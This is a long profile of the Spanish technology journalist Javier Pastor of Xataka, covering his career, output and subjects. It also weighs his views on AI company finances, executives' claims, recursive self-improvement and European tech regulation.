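# Javier Pastor, technology journalist at Xataka: career, subjects and writing on AI

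## From computing to technology journalism, and his role at Xataka

Javier Pastor is a Spanish technology journalist who writes for Xataka, a Spanish-language news site about technology and science. He came to journalism from computing, began writing for a print magazine in 1999, moved to online publications in 2006 and joined Xataka in 2013. By June 2026 he had published more than 10,000 articles there. He also writes a personal technology blog, Incognitosis, which he started in 2005, and he uses the name @javipas on social networks. He is a different person from the academics Javier Pastor and Javier Pastor-Galindo, and from Javier Lacort, Javier Márquez and Javier Penalva, who also write for Xataka.

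### Training and early career

Javier Pastor introduces himself on his Xataka author page as an "informático reconvertido en periodista tecnológico". The site's English edition, Xataka On, translates this as "Computer scientist turned tech journalist", but "computer scientist" suggests a university education, whereas an *informático* is anyone who works with computers for a living, with or without a degree. Neither these short biographies nor a longer one from 2015 mentions a degree, a university or a job in computing.

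The longer biography gives much more detail about his working life. In *And so, it begins*, the opening post of a blog in English, Pastor (2015) dated his first technology writing to 1999, at PC Actual, which he called Spain's leading printed magazine. In 2006 he moved to online journalism as chief editor of The Inquirer ES, the Spanish edition of a British technology news site. He then worked at MuyComputer, a Spanish computing site, until 2013. He did not say when he changed jobs, and his wording leaves it unclear whether he was chief editor of both sites or only the first.

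Pastor had fourteen years of experience when he joined Xataka, about half in print and half online, and had already run a publication. His own account is the only source for the date of the move, because Xataka has left the line "En Xataka desde" ("At Xataka since") blank on his author page. He wrote that account only two years later, while still in the job, so there is little reason to doubt the year.

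### Xataka and its owner

Xataka launched in 2004. When Pastor joined, it belonged to Weblogs SL, a Spanish blog network. By Pastor's figures, the network's blogs together drew over 40 million unique users a month in 2015. Xataka had just over 5 million that August, according to the audience measurement firm comScore. It now belongs to Webedia, a media group whose other Spanish sites include Genbeta and Applesfera.

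According to Xataka On, the Spanish site now has more than 29 million unique users a month. That is about six times the 2015 figure, but the two may not be comparable, because Xataka On names neither the firm that measured the audience nor the countries covered. Both Pastor and Xataka On call the site the leading one of its kind in Spanish, and both have an interest in saying so. Even by the 2015 figure, he was writing for millions of readers.

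The English edition, Xataka On, opened in 2024 with its own editor in chief, Jody Serrano. Many of the Spanish site's writers appear on its staff list, where Pastor ranks fourth with 264 articles, behind Alba Mora (1,599), Karen Alfaro (551) and Miguel Jorge (267). His page there, *Javier Pastor*, has 25 articles for June 2024. He has averaged more than 60 articles a month in Spanish since 2013, so readers in English probably saw well under half of what he wrote.

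María González directs Xataka and Webedia's other technology titles in Spain. On 19 November 2026 she announced what she called the site's biggest change in years. In *Bienvenidos a la nueva Xataka*, González (2026) presented a new front page as the first step away from a site that only publishes articles. A story can now be an analysis, a video, an audio piece, a live conversation or an item that takes a minute to read. She also promised a more personal tone, with the journalists as "faces and voices" of the site, and a way for readers to follow the writers they like and drop the ones they don't. The follow feature was not yet available when the front page changed. It could matter a good deal to a writer such as Pastor, who has a long-standing personal following, because readers would choose him by name instead of coming across him in a list of headlines.

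### What an Editor Senior does

Pastor is an experienced staff writer at Xataka who publishes articles under his own name and does not run the publication. His title in Spanish is "Editor Senior - Tech", and in 2015 he described the job in English as "senior editor". English speakers will probably take that to mean someone who commissions and corrects other people's work, so the title Xataka On uses, "Senior Writer", is closer.

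Xataka's use of the word for other people supports this reading. On Xataka's *Javier Penalva*, the "Editor - Tech" is a teacher and online tutor who contributes hardware reviews, four of them in May and June 2026. Lacort is also an Editor Senior, and on Xataka's *Javier Lacort* he describes himself as a technology analyst and the presenter of the site's daily podcast, Loop Infinito. The title seems to indicate seniority and leave the duties fairly open. Lacort writes articles as well as presenting the podcast, while Pastor's biography mentions only writing at Xataka. It also lists his specialisms, of which AI is now the main one.

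In 2013 he went from chief editor, at least at The Inquirer ES, to staff writer at Xataka, a lower rank. He may not have seen this as a step down, since Xataka was a large site and the job left him free to write all day.

### More than 10,000 articles

On 8 June 2026 Xataka counted 10,069 articles by Pastor. If he wrote all of them after joining in 2013, he has averaged between 750 and 810 a year, or slightly more than two a day, including weekends and holidays.

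His most recent output at that point was close to the average, with 23 articles in the eleven days from 29 May to 8 June. Seventeen of them came out in a single working week, with five on Monday 1 June and two on the Friday. He had apparently kept up a similar rate for thirteen years.

Pastor has published more than four times as many Xataka articles as Lacort, who had 2,180 in November 2026, but their recent output is closer. Xataka lists 18 articles by Lacort for the eleven days from 9 to 19 November and 23 by Pastor for another eleven-day period. The real difference in pace is somewhat larger, because Lacort's period contained nine weekdays and Pastor's only seven, and a few of Lacort's entries look like the new short items. Still, most of the gap in their totals must have opened up in earlier years. Penalva had 19,132 articles in June 2026, nearly twice Pastor's total, although he now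 publishes only a handful of reviews a season.

Working at this pace, Pastor can cover a very wide field and return to a story while it is still developing. In the first three days of June 2026 his subjects included the Bank of Spain's advice to keep some cash at home, a Chinese engineer's laser for killing mosquitoes and the profits that the phone maker Xiaomi earns from services. He wrote about SpaceX on 1 June, after a rocket belonging to its rival Blue Origin exploded, and again on 4 June, when analysts were disputing the price at which SpaceX hoped to sell its shares.

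Pastor published 23 articles over seven weekdays, which leaves less than two and a half hours for each, including reading, assuming he works eight-hour days and no weekends. This estimate is crude, since some articles are much longer than others and some may be finished days before they appear. But that pace leaves little time for finding sources, waiting for documents or testing a device for two weeks, at least as a daily routine.

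Much of the work must therefore start from what other journalists have already found out. In 2015 Pastor wrote that technology news usually appears first in English and that he spent hours a day reading it. *Anthropic, camina o revienta* (Pastor, 2026), for example, discusses the finances of the AI company Anthropic using figures from the news agency Reuters. In such cases he selects the news, explains it in Spanish and gives his opinion about what it means. Some of his work is first-hand, including an interview with Mario Rodríguez, the chief product officer of the software platform GitHub, published on 31 May 2026, and a review of an Apple iMac, published in the English edition in April 2024.

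The report that Pastor drew on is usually a better source for a fact than his article. His articles are the best source for his opinions, but a judgement he reached quickly is weak evidence of a settled view, and much stronger evidence if he repeats it over several years.

He was still writing for Xataka on 29 September 2026, when the Anthropic article appeared. Whether he published there in November and December is unconfirmed. González mentioned the site's journalists only as a group in the November announcement.

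### Incognitosis

Pastor started his blog, Incognitosis, in 2005, while still working in print and a year before he wrote for an online publication. He has kept it up through every change of employer since. In his June 2026 Xataka biography, he says he likes writing about technology so much that he does it both there and on his blog.

The clearest difference between Xataka and his personal blog is who chooses the subject. Pastor said in 2015 that at Xataka he could write about "what we consider important", where "we" means the newsroom. He added that no site could cover all the news and also reflect on how it would affect people's lives. On his blog he doesn't have to keep up with the news, so he can ignore the day's main story or write at length about something that interests him and perhaps few others.

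English speakers can get an idea of the blog's style from The Unshut, the site he opened with his 2015 post. He planned to fill it with translations from Incognitosis and recommendations of other people's articles, and hoped to improve his written English. The posts are chatty and opinionated. In one he admits that he has never been a Nintendo user, because the company's consoles and games always seemed childish to him. In another, from just before Apple's developer conference in June 2020, he says he will return to the subject within a couple of weeks but can't wait until then to write about it. Later that year, the day after Apple presented its first computers with its own M1 processor, he wrote that he believed the chip "changes everything".

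In one post on The Unshut, Pastor complains that Apple's launches disappoint people less than they might because websites have discussed every rumour in advance. He includes himself in the criticism, naming The Unshut among the guilty sites.

Pastor expresses plenty of opinions in his staff work at Xataka, as well as on his blog, Incognitosis. In a Xataka headline from June 2026, he called the European Union's plan for digital sovereignty "a marvellous utopia". He also writes there in the first person. In 2024, Xataka On published his articles about the 5K monitor he had used for years and about reading books on his phone. The blog differs mainly in that it is free of the news schedule and has no newsroom behind it.

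Pastor stopped updating The Unshut, his English-language blog, after a few years. He later returned to it with a post from Incognitosis that he had translated with DeepL, an automatic translation service, and lightly edited. He apologised to readers in advance for the result.

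## The subjects he covers, and how AI became a main one

Pastor writes in his Spanish and English biographies that he has covered almost everything related to technology. His articles do range that widely, but AI is now their most common subject. In a sample from mid-2026, between a third and a half of his articles are about AI. The share was at least as high among his articles on Xataka On in the spring and summer of 2024, so the shift to AI had happened by then.

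### Hardware, operating systems and cryptocurrencies

Pastor tends to write about hardware from a buyer's point of view. On 3 July 2024 he reported that manufacturers believed they could make a 20-terabyte solid-state drive for $300 by 2027. A month later he wrote about the "forever mouse", an idea from the accessory maker Logitech for a mouse that would last for years and might come with a subscription. He thought it should be repairable and didn't need a subscription.

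Prices had risen by June 2026. On 2 June he wrote about suggestions from AMD, a processor maker, for upgrading a PC without taking out "a second mortgage". The article's web address includes the words "crisis componentes" (components crisis). Three days earlier he had argued that a new Apple laptop, the MacBook Neo, had exposed the weaknesses of its competitors, and that other manufacturers were now trying to catch up.

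His writing on operating systems is mostly about Windows, and much of it is critical of Microsoft. On 24 June 2024 he reported that Microsoft had removed its instructions for setting up Windows 11 with a local account, which exists only on the user's computer. Two days later he accused the company of "reverting to its old ways" by making people use OneDrive, its online storage service, when they installed Windows.

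Xataka's English edition also lists a more technical article by Pastor, dated 22 July 2024, about the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that had crashed millions of Windows computers three days earlier. The article explained kernel mode, the level at which the core of an operating system runs. Software at that level has full access to the machine, so an error there can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

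Both biographies mention cryptocurrencies, but he doesn't seem to write about them very often. Only one of his first 54 articles in English covers them, a piece from 1 June 2024 about researchers who cracked the password of an old digital wallet with $3 million at stake. In one of 22 Spanish articles from late May and early June 2026, he wrote that Bitcoin was collapsing again, and that this time there were serious doubts about whether it would recover.

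### Companies, space and his own devices

Nearly all of this work involves large technology companies. Of the 54 English headlines, nine name Microsoft and eight name Google, including one that names both. Some of these articles are about AI, but others cover a leak of documents about how Google ranks search results, or the years of location data that Google Maps has collected. He also covered two rival social networks, reporting Twitter's change of web address to X.com in May 2024 and Threads' growth to 175 million monthly users that July.

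The 22 Spanish headlines from 2026 mention Anthropic and SpaceX twice each, but not Microsoft or Google. Eleven days is far too short a period to show that he has lost interest in Microsoft or Google, and Anthropic and SpaceX were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. He now does a fair amount of business journalism, though he doesn't mention business among his specialisms. Xataka placed five of the 22 articles in its section on companies and the economy, more than in any other section except the one for AI.

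He writes about both space science and the space industry. On 1 July 2024 he wrote about an asteroid the size of one of the Giza pyramids, which NASA had detected only two weeks before it passed the Earth. In a June 2026 article about the explosion of Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, he considered the failure much more serious than SpaceX's rocket explosions, which he called "fuegos artificiales" (fireworks).

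Pastor sometimes writes about devices he owns or has tried. In an article on 5K monitors, he wrote that he couldn't understand why the industry had not made them mainstream, and in one on reading books on a phone, he recommended apps. When he reviewed the M3 iMac, he found it more powerful than its predecessor and better for games, in the same casing. He also brings his preferences into news stories. In July 2024, when Google was reportedly preparing a rival to a Windows feature, he added that at first glance he preferred Google's version.

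### When the shift began

Generative AI reached a wide public in 2022. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from text, came out in the spring and summer, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Given how often he publishes, Pastor very probably wrote about them at the time. But it isn't possible to date the start of his shift towards AI from his own texts, or to say what he thought of ChatGPT in its first weeks.

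The earliest firm evidence comes from 8 May 2024, when two of his articles appeared in English. One was about deepfakes, realistic fake images made with AI, which showed celebrities at the Met Gala in New York and fooled even the singer Katy Perry's mother. In the other, he explained why Apple had introduced its M4 chip a year earlier than expected: "The Culprit Is, Of Course, AI." The "of course" suggests that he already saw AI as an obvious explanation for what technology companies did.

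His biographies changed more slowly than his work. His Xataka On biography lists his specialisms as hardware, operating systems and cryptocurrencies, and doesn't mention AI. In his Spanish biography, as of June 2026, he leaves out hardware and names operating systems, cryptocurrencies "y especialmente en IA" (and especially AI).

The English biography was already out of date in July 2024, when half of his articles on the site were about AI, and it did not change as he published more there. The difference between the two versions is therefore not evidence that he took up AI between them. He also still covers hardware. Four of the 22 Spanish articles from 2026 are in the sections for computers and components, compared with one on cryptocurrencies and none that is mainly about an operating system. The biographies, including the strong word "especialmente", are good evidence of how he wants to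 present himself but poor evidence of how he divides his time.

### How much of his work concerns AI

Eight (36%) of 22 Spanish articles Pastor published between 29 May and 8 June 2026 are in the section "robotica-e-ia" (robotics and AI). The section names come from the articles' web addresses. The count leaves out a 23rd article, a look back at OpenAI's position in 2022, because its section is unconfirmed.

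Some of Pastor's articles about AI are filed in other sections. His piece on Anthropic's sale of shares is under business, one on data centres in space is under space, and one on computer makers earning record profits from AI servers is under computers. Including these three brings the total to eleven, or half. The total excludes an article about Tesla's self-driving software, which is a form of AI but not generative AI.

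The English articles have no such sections, so the only way to classify them is by headline. An article counts here as being about AI if its headline makes that clear, by using the term or by naming an AI company, a chatbot or other assistant, an image generator or deepfakes. Of his first 54 articles in English, 27 meet this test. All but the iMac review were published between 8 May and 5 July 2024.

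Another five articles are about AI, although their headlines don't make that clear. Three cover either Recall, a Windows feature that uses AI to search past images of the user's screen, or Google's answer to it. The other two are about Google's redesigned search engine and about Nvidia chips that Elon Musk diverted from Tesla to X.

By the same headline test, only seven articles in the Spanish sample are about AI. The interview with GitHub's chief product officer, for example, doesn't count because its headline mentions only the future of programming.

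| Sample | Articles | Headline clearly about AI | Including less obvious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, April to July 2024 | 54 | 27 (50%) | 32 (59%) |
| Spanish, May to June 2026 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 11 (50%) |

The apparent fall in AI's share of his work between 2024 and 2026 is probably misleading. Xataka On carried only some of his articles, and its editors had much more reason to choose those about OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, which interest readers anywhere, than to translate the Bank of Spain's advice on keeping cash at home. If they did favour AI, it made up less than half of everything he wrote in 2024, and its share may have risen since.

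The Spanish sample is small, so a single article more or less changes the share by four to five percentage points. The English figure is steadier. Five of the next ten articles that Xataka On published, between 22 July and 6 August 2024, were clearly about AI, including one on a text detector that OpenAI had developed but was holding back. AI is by far the most common subject in both samples, but the counts can't show whether he writes about it more than he did two years ago.

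The kind of AI story he writes has changed more visibly. Many of the 2024 articles are about products, often ones that had gone wrong. On 24 May he reported that Google's AI had taken its suggestion to glue cheese to a pizza from an eleven-year-old comment on the forum Reddit. In June he wrote about a version of Stable Diffusion that was producing "monstrous human bodies", and about Amazon's chaotic attempt to turn its voice assistant Alexa into a competitor to ChatGPT. He also wrote about money, reporting in May that Microsoft had spent nearly $30 billion on AI, but it was one theme among several.

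Two of the eight articles in the AI section in 2026 are about waste. One covers Amazon asking its staff not to use AI just for the sake of it, and the other covers companies paying for tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI providers measure use) that do nothing useful. Others cover France's attempt to overtake Spain as a location for data centres and Russia's absence from the AI race. None is about the launch or failure of a new product. By then his readers had presumably been using chatbots for years, so an explanation of what one could do would no longer have been news.

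Pastor still writes about new kinds of AI. On 16 September 2026, his article *La nueva idea de uno de los creadores de ChatGPT* (Pastor, 2026) introduced readers to a start-up by Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher. Its AI can't write, which Pastor presented as its advantage. Almeida had co-written the InstructGPT study, which trained a language model to follow instructions by rewarding the answers that people preferred. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in much the same way, so Pastor could call Almeida one of ChatGPT's creators. The description is a little generous, but far more readers of a general technology site will have heard of ChatGPT than of InstructGPT.

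### Old subjects, new reasons to write about them

Counting articles by subject also understates how far AI has entered the rest of his work. Many of his AI articles are also about computers, which he has followed for a long time. In June 2024 he covered the first Copilot+ PCs, laptops with a processor designed to run AI locally. He was impressed by the efficiency of Lenovo's model but considered its AI still a promise. The next day he wrote that Microsoft had tried to sell a new era of PCs with AI and had so far delivered everything except the AI.

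Pastor's Windows coverage also turned to AI. On 21 May 2024 he described Recall to readers as something like a photographic memory for the PC. Two days later he focused on how much trust Microsoft was asking of people who switched it on. Recall keeps a record of everything on the screen, which raises questions about storage, permissions and security, all familiar subjects for a writer on operating systems.

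By 2026 AI had also led Pastor to write about companies that make ordinary machines. Xataka lists two such articles on 1 June. In one, he reported that computer manufacturers were having historic results because of AI servers rather than computers, which he called striking. The other was about Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI computing and which now wanted the same position in laptops. He thought it had a lot of work to do. On 5 June he wrote about data centres in orbit, an idea he said looked crazy but made much more sense than it seemed to.

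Some of his subjects have changed little. His June 2026 article on Bitcoin covered a fall in its price, and the one on the MacBook Neo was about whether people could buy a better laptop.

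## What he argues about AI companies, risk and regulation

In his 2026 articles, Pastor mostly accepts that AI is becoming more capable, and directs his criticism at its cost and the executives who sell it. He is also pessimistic about Europe's rules for technology companies and its chances of managing without American ones. He often states these opinions most bluntly in headlines. Headlines are written to attract readers in a line or two, so they are weaker evidence of what he thinks than arguments he develops over several paragraphs.

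### What AI costs and what it earns

Pastor published three sceptical articles on the economics of AI in Xataka in early June 2026. On 2 June he compared Anthropic's planned flotation with the 1995 flotation of Netscape, which made an early web browser, and called the resemblance "preocupante" (worrying). The same day he wrote that companies had gone from "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, to "tokenwasting". On 3 June he introduced a website that tracks whether AI makes money, and in the headline he called AI's profitability "inexistente" (non-existent).

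Pastor complains that companies waste most of their tokens, which he considers a bigger problem than how many they use. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), published on the same day as his article, described technology companies that rank their staff by the tokens they consume and reward those at the top. It also contained the best defence of the practice. Supporters see it as a necessary push, because many developers distrust AI's output and avoid using it. On that view, some waste is necessary to get people to learn a new tool. But ranking staff by consumption rewards useless work as much as useful work, and Amazon had already had to rein in its own staff.

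Events soon supported Pastor's view. On 19 June, Tan (2026) reported in *Las empresas impulsaron el tokenmaxxing, pero les resultó carísimo* that companies had found heavy use too expensive and were changing course. By late July there was a backlash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in May that he was excited to see what tokenmaxxing start-ups would do. In June he called spending the most valid criticism of AI, according to *Sam Altman, sobre el derroche OpenAI* (de Luis, 2026), published in Xataka.

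Waste by customers doesn't make AI companies unprofitable, however. The companies are paid for wasted tokens too, so the waste raises their revenue in the short term, but they face a danger later, when customers cut back.

The loss Anthropic reported in October is weak evidence for Pastor's view on profitability. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and lost $80.7 billion, according to ADSLZone's *Revolucionar todas las actividades humanas* (2026), but most of that loss came from accounting adjustments. It is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic earns more from its customers than it spends on serving them and developing new models.

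Worries like the Netscape comparison were common that week. On 2 June, *Top analyst sees ‘opening of the floodgates for the IPO market’* (O'Brien, 2026) also reported comparisons with the dotcom bubble. Netscape's shares more than doubled on their first day, although the company had yet to make a profit. Many people date the start of the dotcom boom, which ended in the crash of 2000, to that day.

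Revenue growth is the best answer to the comparison. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, but its revenue was more than doubling every quarter, according to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). Growth that fast can justify a price that would be absurd for a slower company, provided it lasts. By October, that was in doubt. *Anthropic* (2026), from the Spanish financial site Finanzas.com, listed slowing sales, huge spending commitments and growing competition among the risks of the flotation. Gestión's *Cómo la salida a bolsa de Anthropic marca un momento decisivo* (2026) likewise described extraordinary growth alongside uncertainty about demand.

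Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had hoped to raise $100 billion, according to La Nación's *Anthropic, la creadora de la IA Claude, publica su solicitud para cotizar* (2026), but Maldonado (2026) reported in *Anthropic fija en 83 dólares el precio de su salida a bolsa* that it raised $81 billion at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. After the first day of trading, on 19 November, it was worth $1.75 trillion, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

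That is about 17% above the offer price, a much smaller rise than Netscape's on its first day. Still, $1.75 trillion is more than 50 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, though the multiple is lower if sales have kept growing. A successful first day doesn't refute Pastor's comparison, since Netscape also had one and the dotcom crash came almost five years later.

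The article's web address suggests he also thought Anthropic's head start was terrible news for Altman. OpenAI has since postponed its own IPO until 2027, as La Nación noted, so Anthropic did go public first.

On 3 September, Pastor (2026) made a more detailed case about competition in *OpenAI y Anthropic tienen un problema*. He argued that AI companies were starting to compete on how much "intelligence" a customer gets per dollar, rather than on who had the most intelligent model. Cheap models used to be much worse than the best ones, but he thought this was changing very quickly and gave two new models as evidence.

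Pastor granted that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was not the most advanced model, but said that the gap had narrowed and that it was easily ahead on speed and cost. It scored 59 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, announced a few hours later, scored 61 at a higher setting. Google's model cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. It was much faster than the other leading models and cost about $0.58 per task in the firm's tests.

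A defender of OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that an index score averages many tests, while customers pay for the best models to do the hardest jobs. If a cheap model fails at one of those jobs, someone has to find the mistake and redo the work, which can easily cost more than the tokens saved. Both companies can also sell cheaper models of their own. Pastor's figure for cost per task is still better evidence than the price of a token, because a model with cheap tokens may need many of them. Customers were indeed looking for cheaper AI that summer.

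The September article also strengthens the comparison with Netscape. Microsoft gave its browser away with Windows, which it could afford because it earned its money elsewhere, and Netscape lost most of its market. Google and Meta earn their money from advertising and can afford to sell AI for very little, but Anthropic has no such business to support it. This danger is more specific than a general stock market bubble, and it could hurt Anthropic even if demand for AI keeps growing.

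### Whether to believe AI executives

On 10 August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a manifesto about superintelligence, AI that would surpass human intelligence. Pastor (2026) answered it the next day in *Mark Zuckerberg se ha propuesto ser el único CEO no-apocalíptico y humanista*. He noted that some of its 6,578 words came up suspiciously often: "people" 69 times, "power" 37 and "everyone" 36.

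Much of the article summarizes Zuckerberg's views. In the manifesto, the main purpose of superintelligence is to invent new things, and it may create jobs by helping people start tiny companies. Other AI companies build mainly for businesses and governments, whereas Meta wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence. Zuckerberg argues that wide distribution would keep power in balance because, for example, nobody would have an unfair advantage if everybody had a superintelligent lawyer.

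Pastor responds to Meta's plan with "Muy bonito todo, pero..." (All very nice, but...). The plan requires an AI agent that knows everything that matters to its user and works day and night, for example through a pair of glasses. Meta promises private modes and compares their protection with WhatsApp's encryption. But people would have to trust Meta blindly, which Pastor thinks seems impossible given its record. He also suspects that Zuckerberg wants Meta to control AI, despite saying that no company should.

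This is a good objection to Meta's product but a weak one to Zuckerberg's political argument. Anyone who uses such an agent hands over a lot of personal information, so the company's past behaviour is evidence about what it will do next. But whether it is dangerous to concentrate superintelligence in a few hands doesn't depend on who raises the question.

Zuckerberg had already made that argument in July. Montoro (2026), in *La concentración de la superinteligencia podría deformar la economía y la política*, summarised a newspaper column in which Zuckerberg wrote that trusting an absolute power to protect humanity had never guaranteed good results. Babiloni (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg*, quoted him as saying that no single benevolent superintelligence could be aligned with everyone at once. A reader who distrusts Meta can accept both points, since distrust of large companies is a good reason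 to want power spread widely.

Meta's release of Muse Glimmer also partly answers the charge of blind trust. Parolari (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg acaba de plantear la batalla que decidirá quién controla la superinteligencia* that Meta released the model along with the manifesto and that it can run on a person's own computer. Someone who runs it at home doesn't need to send Meta their conversations. But Muse Glimmer is far less capable than the superintelligence in the manifesto, and an agent that watches through glasses all day would probably depend on Meta's servers.

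A stronger objection to Zuckerberg came from inside Meta three months later. *El jefe de IA de Meta duda* (Alcolea, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, the company's head of AI, doubted that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more intelligent than they are. If Wang is right, giving everybody a superintelligence would leave billions of people with something none of them can control, even if Zuckerberg's motives were entirely good.

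Pastor had gone further on 30 May, when he told readers in a headline that their chief executive had developed "delirios de grandeza" (delusions of grandeur) about AI, and that this was part of a pattern. That may well describe some executives, but their forecasts can still come true.

The record of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shows why the forecasts need checking one by one. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. After the deadline, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that this was true even at Anthropic. It was true there by November 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Amodei was right about the direction, but his prediction came true about a year late and at only one company.

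Suspicion of motives is no better as an argument against warnings. Readers have some reason for caution when a company calls its technology dangerous, because the company is also advertising how powerful that technology is. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had no product to advertise when he wrote, in a passage Huamani quotes, that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

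Since at least 2024, Pastor has taken an interest in what companies stand to gain. In headlines on Xataka On that year, he called Apple's AI features "the Perfect Excuse to Buy More iPhones" and said that Microsoft probably wanted to get rid of its partner OpenAI. This kind of suspicion is useful when he writes about products, because readers are deciding whether to spend money.

### Capability and catastrophic risk

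Pastor reacts most clearly to the possible dangers of advanced AI in *La IA de Anthropic ya escribe el 80% de su propio código* (Pastor, 2026). He reported on 5 June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. The article's subject was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one still. He called the idea "fascinante e inquietante a partes iguales" (fascinating and disquieting in equal parts).

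Most of the rest is Anthropic's account. Its engineers wrote all their code by hand until 2023, copied short pieces from chatbots in 2024 and began using agents that could work on whole files in 2025. Now they direct and review what Claude writes. Pastor found the effect on their work spectacular, and reported that each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* compares the output with 2024 alone.

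He also cited, and slightly misread, measurements by METR, which tests AI models. He wrote that GPT-3.5 could work alone for about 35 seconds in 2022, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could now work for 16 hours without a break. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The progress is real, but a model may finish a 16-hour task much faster than that, and it will fail at many others of the same length.

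In his headline, Pastor explained the 80% figure by saying that AIs would inevitably improve themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contradicts this, stating that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable" and that the company has not reached it. The paper also calls for a way for the world to pause AI development and verify that everyone has stopped (as The Next Web reported), which would be worth building only if people can still choose whether AIs improve themselves.

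The best argument for calling AI development "inevitable" is competition. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so each has a reason to continue even if they would all prefer to wait. Anthropic says it has some freedom to choose its pace. In November Amodei compared AI development to a car that could now do 200 miles an hour, and said the company might drive at 90 while it worked out how to go faster safely. But 90 is still faster than the 60 he started from, and Anthropic now has shareholders who expect profits.

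Evidence since June gives more support to Pastor's view of the direction of progress. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude was doing 26% of the work to develop its new models, up from nothing in February, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026). This measures self-improvement better than the share of code does, because developing a model also involves deciding what to try and interpreting the results. The figure is much lower than 80%, but it rose very quickly. Europa Press reported that by November Anthropic considered a drastic acceleration "imminent".

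In 2024 Pastor covered two researchers with very different expectations of AI. On 24 May he wrote about Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who was sure that language models such as ChatGPT would not replicate human intelligence because they had little understanding of the physical world and could not really reason or plan. On 20 June he wrote about Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose new company intended to build a superintelligence with "nuclear"-level safety. Both headlines attribute the opinions to the researchers, so neither shows that Pastor agreed.

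Models' achievements since then weaken LeCun's case but don't settle it. A system that does a quarter of the work of developing its successor can evidently plan in some useful sense. This doesn't show that it has human intelligence, but it could cause great harm or great benefit even without that.

Pastor doesn't seem to have taken a clear position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. His word "disquieting" expresses a reaction, but he doesn't estimate how likely disaster is or say what anyone should do about it. When he called Zuckerberg the "non-apocalyptic" chief executive, he was describing how AI companies present themselves, without saying whether the apocalyptic ones are right.

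He has been more definite about harms that already exist. In July 2024 he wrote that companies were training AI models on photographs of children no matter what their parents did to prevent it. The day before, he had cited OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Mac as an example of why AI needed more security.

Pastor expressed no clear earlier view on catastrophe, so there is no evidence that he has changed his mind about it. His opinion of what AI can do has changed more clearly. In June 2024 he wrote that big technology companies could not let their AI "keep messing up on this scale", and that ChatGPT and its rivals were boring. By September 2026 he thought that even the cheap models were good enough to worry OpenAI and Anthropic.

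### Europe's rules and its plan for independence

On 26 June 2024 Pastor wrote that the European Union's "regulatory obsession" would lead AI to advance at two speeds, and that Europe would lose. Five days earlier Apple had said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a law that requires the largest technology companies to open their products to competitors. Meta had also paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts after Ireland's data protection regulator objected.

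The strongest version of the argument is that such delays compound. Europeans get new tools later, so their companies learn to use them later and have less chance of building on them. Even a sensible rule may add to the delay. Laws written for one generation of technology may also fit the next one badly, and large American companies can more easily afford lawyers to deal with those laws than European start-ups can.

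Budd (2026), a British designer and investor, doubts that regulation explains the gap. He agrees that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is annoying, but he isn't convinced that it explains Silicon Valley. He adds that markets consist of rules, such as contracts, company law and courts. This is a good reply to those who blame Europe's general lag on regulation, since the lag is much older than the laws on AI. It is less effective against Pastor's narrower complaint, because Apple cited an EU law as its reason for withholding a product.

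Enrique Dans, who teaches innovation at IE University in Madrid and has written a daily blog since 2003, defends the attitude behind the rules. In a September 2026 post called "Europa no es tecnófoba: tiene memoria" (Europe is not technophobic: it has a memory), he introduced his article for a special issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on what went wrong with the internet. Dans argues that Europe learned to distrust large technology companies before America did. On this view, Europe's attitude is a response to experience, so "obsession" is the wrong word for it.

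US intelligence agencies have long used the dominance of American technology companies to access European users' data, according to a study from the EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025). The study describes trust between the EU and the United States on digital matters as fragile even before Donald Trump returned to the White House.

Dans shows that distrust can be reasonable, but not that any particular law works or does more good than harm. Europe could be right to distrust the companies and still fall behind because of how it regulates them. Pastor and Dans may disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Like Dans, Pastor has judged a technology company by its past conduct, telling readers in August 2026 that Meta's record made it seem impossible to trust.

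That makes his position on Europe less coherent. If Meta's promises are worth so little, people need protection that doesn't depend on trust, most obviously laws or European alternatives. But he criticised the laws in 2024, and in June 2026 he called the digital sovereignty plan, which is meant to help Europe compete with the United States in technology, a "marvellous utopia".

He can avoid outright contradiction by holding that both aims are good but that Europe is pursuing them badly. The word "marvellous" suggests some sympathy with the plan, even if he doubts it can work. Its defenders can reply that Europe doesn't have to match the United States in everything to benefit. A European service good enough for a hospital or a ministry would reduce its dependence on American companies, even if most people kept using ChatGPT.
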